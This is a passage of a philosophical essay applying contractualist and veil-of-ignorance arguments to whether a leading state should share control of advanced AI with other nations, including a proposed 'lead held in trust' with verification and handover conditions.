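Dworkin concluded that the original position must rest on a right people already have to equal concern and respect in the design of the political institutions that govern them. On this view, the official should listen to the parties because outsiders are her equals, and the veil is a way of working out what that requires. Under unipolar control, it would be hard for followers of Nagel or Blake to object that American institutions don't govern Bolivians. But the right is very abstract. Dworkin notes that one person might think it requires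 equal incomes and another the highest average welfare. So the right gives the official a reason to take outsiders seriously, but doesn't tell her how much control to share.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, points out that most moral duties don't depend on consent. A rule against harming people unnecessarily applies even to those who haven't agreed to it. The objection that hypothetical consent doesn't bind is more serious for principles that a state enforces, because actual consent seems to matter there.

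Stark doesn't discuss AI, but her distinction helps here. A duty not to dominate other countries resembles the ordinary duty not to harm people, while a world body's power to tax and command countries looks more like state authority. The parties' choice may therefore be a better reason for a leading state not to dominate others than for anyone to be given power to rule.

Stark also separates whether a principle is justified from whether someone has a reason to comply with it. The official may agree that sharing control is fair and still ask what her country would gain. While the race is undecided, she can think of sharing as insurance. Once her country has won, the remaining reasons are mostly moral, and she will be tempted to underrate them. Imagining that she doesn't know her nationality may help, as it did for the older Americans in the ventilator experiments.

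### Justifying control to one person at a time

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon does without the veil, so everyone knows who they are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, he holds that an act is wrong if any principles "that no one could reasonably reject" would forbid it. The official considers the Bolivian's objection because she wants to be able to justify herself to other people, not because she might turn out to be Bolivian.

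Scanlon compares objections one person at a time and doesn't add them up. In the earlier example, an insider loses 25 points if control is shared (90 minus 65), and an outsider loses 50 if a domineering leader has control instead (65 minus 15). The outsider's objection is stronger, and it would still be stronger if everyone else in the world were an insider.

People can also object to the way an arrangement treats them. Suppose a lawn will survive if 90 percent of people keep off it. Even someone who would prefer that nobody walk on the grass can object to a rule that lets only a privileged racial minority do so.

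AI could present a similar problem if the world is safe only when most countries refrain from training the most powerful models. A Bolivian could accept that Bolivia must refrain but reject a rule that exempts Americans because they are American. The US government might answer that the exemption is based on competence, like a licence to handle explosives. But a separate authority issues those licences and can revoke them.

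### Prospects beforehand and results afterwards

An outsider's complaint can depend on whether we judge an arrangement by her prospects beforehand or by what happens to her afterwards. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses an example by Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless we choose one of three vaccines:

- a safe vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs;
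- a risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying;
- a selective vaccine saves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can identify in advance.

If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, each child can expect 8 from the safe vaccine and 9.99 from the risky one, so the risky vaccine gives every child better prospects. But the safe one is better if we judge by results, because about 1,000 children will die from the virus if we choose the risky one, and each has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. The selective vaccine is worse than the safe one on either view, because the 1,000 children it can't help have no chance from the start.

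If the leader is 80 percent likely to be decent, someone who knows she is an outsider has an expected utility of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 15 = 67 under unipolar control. She would get 65 under shared control, so she has no complaint beforehand. She would have one if the chance of a decent leader were below about 77 percent. But if the leader turns out to be domineering, she ends up with 15 and has a very strong complaint.

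The comparison with the vaccines is imperfect because outsiders would largely share the same fate. When a million children face separate risks, we know that some will die, but with one leader there is an 80 percent chance that no outsider suffers. Someone who judges by results therefore still has to decide whether a possible victim counts. If every possible victim counts fully, however unlikely the harm, the test becomes almost as cautious as maximin.

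Judging by prospects can also favour insiders. If the leader is only 50 percent likely to be decent, an outsider's expected loss under unipolar control is 17.5 points, while an insider's under shared control is 25. If only the size of the loss mattered, the insider would have the stronger complaint unless the chance of a decent leader fell below about 38 percent. But under Scanlon's test, other things matter too. Insiders may have little reason to complain about losing the final say over everyone else, just as the privileged minority has little reason to complain about losing its special right to walk on the grass.

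Rüger argues against judging by prospects, at least in Frick's version. In one of his examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. We must let him fire either at the ordinary box, which would kill the hostage inside, or at the 25 heavy boxes, which would leave those hostages disfigured but with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, Scanlon's approach requires us to save her.

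When the boxes are opaque, each hostage can expect about 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. If we judge by the hostages' prospects, we should now let someone die. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should change what we ought to do.

His example is also a problem for the veil of ignorance, which makes all the boxes opaque. Parties who maximise expected utility would let the hostage die, while parties who use maximin would not. In practice, a leading state shouldn't be able to strengthen its case by not finding out whom its rule would hurt. If its plans depend on taking Bolivia's lithium, Bolivians are already in the ordinary box.

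*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for gaps in our knowledge. The 80 percent chance of a decent leader partly reflects such a gap. If the leader has already decided to exploit a particular country, people there may have a full complaint now, even though nobody outside the government can tell yet.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon favoured judging by results in 1998, but he and most others who share his approach now judge by prospects or combine the two. Frances Kamm's ambulance example shows why a combination is attractive. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would still let a driver brake for a particular pedestrian even if the delay would kill five patients on board. Outsiders might similarly accept some risk in letting one state lead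 but keep their right to stop it once it starts harming particular people.

Some people bear risks from activities that don't benefit them. Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern technology, lives under a flight path and dies when debris falls from a plane. Even before the accident, flying offered him only danger. One way to justify the risk to Jeb is that he benefits from a broader rule that lets everyone pursue their own way of life, including some activities that put others at slight risk. This justification works badly for unipolar control, because the leading state takes risks with everyone's future while preventing other countries from doing the same.

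Judging only by prospects also makes it hard to explain what we owe victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this approach can't account for their right to reasonable compensation. If a leading state's rule turned out badly for outsiders, it could tell them that its rule had been a good bet for them and that it owed them nothing. The parties therefore have a reason to agree on compensation in advance.

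### Duties to one's own citizens

The official might answer that her job is to look after Americans. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) argues that nations are valuable to their members and support democracy and social justice, and that special duties to fellow citizens are part of what holds a nation together. He concludes that some priority for fellow citizens is justified but must be balanced against human rights and fair dealings with people elsewhere.

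Pogge claims that nationality is just another accident of birth. In a reply to Nils Holtug, which *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* summarises, Miller says that calling nationality "morally arbitrary" begs the question. He has a point, because nobody deserves their parents either, yet most people think parents may give their own children priority. That priority has limits: a mother may pay for her son's piano lessons, but she may not bribe his examiner.

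*What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (Goodin 1988) gives such duties less independent weight, treating them as a way of dividing up duties that we owe to everyone. The American government looks after Americans because people are generally better off when a particular government is responsible for them. This division of labour would break down if one state gained enough power to stop other governments from protecting their citizens. On Goodin's argument, that state would then seem to be directly responsible for those people.

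The parties in the global original position could accept much of this. A Nigerian would probably want a government that paid special attention to Nigerians, so the parties would have no reason to forbid governments from ever favoring their own citizens. But they would want to limit what one country could do to another for the sake of its own citizens.

Even substantial priority for citizens changes the earlier numbers surprisingly little. If the American government counts each citizen twice as heavily as each foreigner, unipolar control is justified when the leader is at least 74 percent likely to be decent, down from 75 percent. At ten times the weight, the threshold is 61 percent. To justify unipolar control by a leader who is only 50 percent likely to be decent, the government would have to give each American about 17 times the weight of each foreigner. Many governments may behave as though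 foreigners mattered even less than this, but that is hard to defend as moderate loyalty.

In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Cibralic (2026) uses Thomas Nagel's distinction between *agent-neutral* and *agent-relative* reasons. Agent-neutral reasons, such as the badness of suffering, apply to everyone, while agent-relative reasons, such as the duties of a job, depend on who you are. National leaders have agent-relative duties to protect their citizens, but transformative AI also gives them agent-neutral duties to prevent grave harm to anyone. Nagel thought that practical reasoning can't remove the tension between these two kinds of reasons.

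Cibralic treats catastrophic and irreversible risks as a limit on which strategies are permissible, rather than simply weighing these duties against each other. Leaders may make trade-offs in favour of their own citizens only within that limit. This is close to what the parties would want, since a party who might be anyone would be unlikely to let a government risk humanity's survival for a national advantage.

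But the limit can also rule out sharing control. Suppose leaders may not choose a strategy with more than a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 5 percent under unipolar control and 20 percent under shared control, only unipolar control is permissible. If the risks are reversed, only shared control is. If every option, including doing nothing, has a risk above 10 percent, the leaders need some other way to choose.

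How closely Cibralic's rule matches what the parties would choose also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A government that no one could ever remove would be an irreversible harm even if it killed nobody. If permanent domination counts, the rule excludes much of what the parties fear. If only mass death counts, the rule gives less protection than the parties would want, because it could allow an American president to choose permanent control over Bolivians for a small gain to Americans.

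### When a rival will not hold back

The official's hardest question is what the United States should do if a rival such as China will seek dominance whatever the United States does. Rawls started with a world in which all peoples are well-ordered and then extended his theory to harder cases, including states that wage aggressive war. The parties could likewise choose a rule for less than ideal conditions.

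Suppose they think one contender is 70 percent likely to be decent if it gains control and its rival is 30 percent likely. Using the earlier formula, and ignoring differences in population and catastrophe risk, control by the first contender is worth 61.7 and control by the rival 36.7. Shared control is best, at 65, but if the first contender holds back, the rival may take over instead. On these numbers, holding back is worth it only if it has at least an 88 percent chance of leading to shared control.

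This suggests an argument for what could be called a *lead held in trust*. No one seems to have developed this argument for AI, so what follows is a reconstruction.

1. The parties want rules that protect people even when some states break them.
2. If a rival will seek dominance regardless, a ban on leading restrains only the states that obey it.
3. A lead by one of those states could leave outsiders better off than the rival's victory would.
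4. The parties would therefore permit such a lead, but only as far and for as long as it is needed to prevent that victory.

The permission would need strict conditions. Outsiders must be able to verify the limits on the leader's power, because a domineering government would make the same promises as a decent one. The leader must share the gains from the beginning and must not be able to withdraw them over a dispute with another country. It must also hand over control by a set date to a body ready to receive it, and it must not be able to postpone that date just by declaring that the danger continues.

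History gives some reason to worry about the handover. After the First World War, the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern what is now Namibia as a "sacred trust of civilisation". The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but Namibia did not become independent until 24 years later, in 1990, even though South Africa was far from dominating the world.

A leading state that seeks control should also have to show that nothing less would work. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) warns that an all-out race would itself be a serious danger to American security. It proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised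 the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. If a country can withstand a rival's lead, it has a much weaker case for seeking control itself. Even a need to stay level or slightly ahead is not a reason to seek power over everyone else.

But every contender can claim the same permission. The United States can cite China's ambitions, China can cite American export controls, and each can treat the other's preparations as evidence for its own claim. If the two are equally likely to win the race, control by the winner is worth 49.2 on average, and a 15 percent risk of catastrophe during the race would reduce this to 41.8. Both countries could follow a rule meant to protect outsiders and still leave those outsiders much worse off than under shared control.

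The conditions partly answer this objection. A government that intends to hand over control loses relatively little by accepting inspections and an end date while it still needs other countries, whereas one that intends to stay in charge loses a great deal. If only one contender accepts, outsiders have some reason to prefer it. If neither accepts, neither has the permission. If both accept and can verify each other's compliance, it is no longer true that a rival will seek dominance regardless, so they should share control instead.

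A government could still accept the conditions insincerely and break them once it was strong enough. Someone also has to judge whether it is meeting them, and the contenders can't be trusted to judge themselves. Countries with no chance of leading, such as Bolivia and Nigeria, are better judges because they have no lead to defend. But they may depend on one of the contenders for loans, chips or security, so the parties would want inspectors from many countries and a way to protect the inspectors' countries from retaliation.
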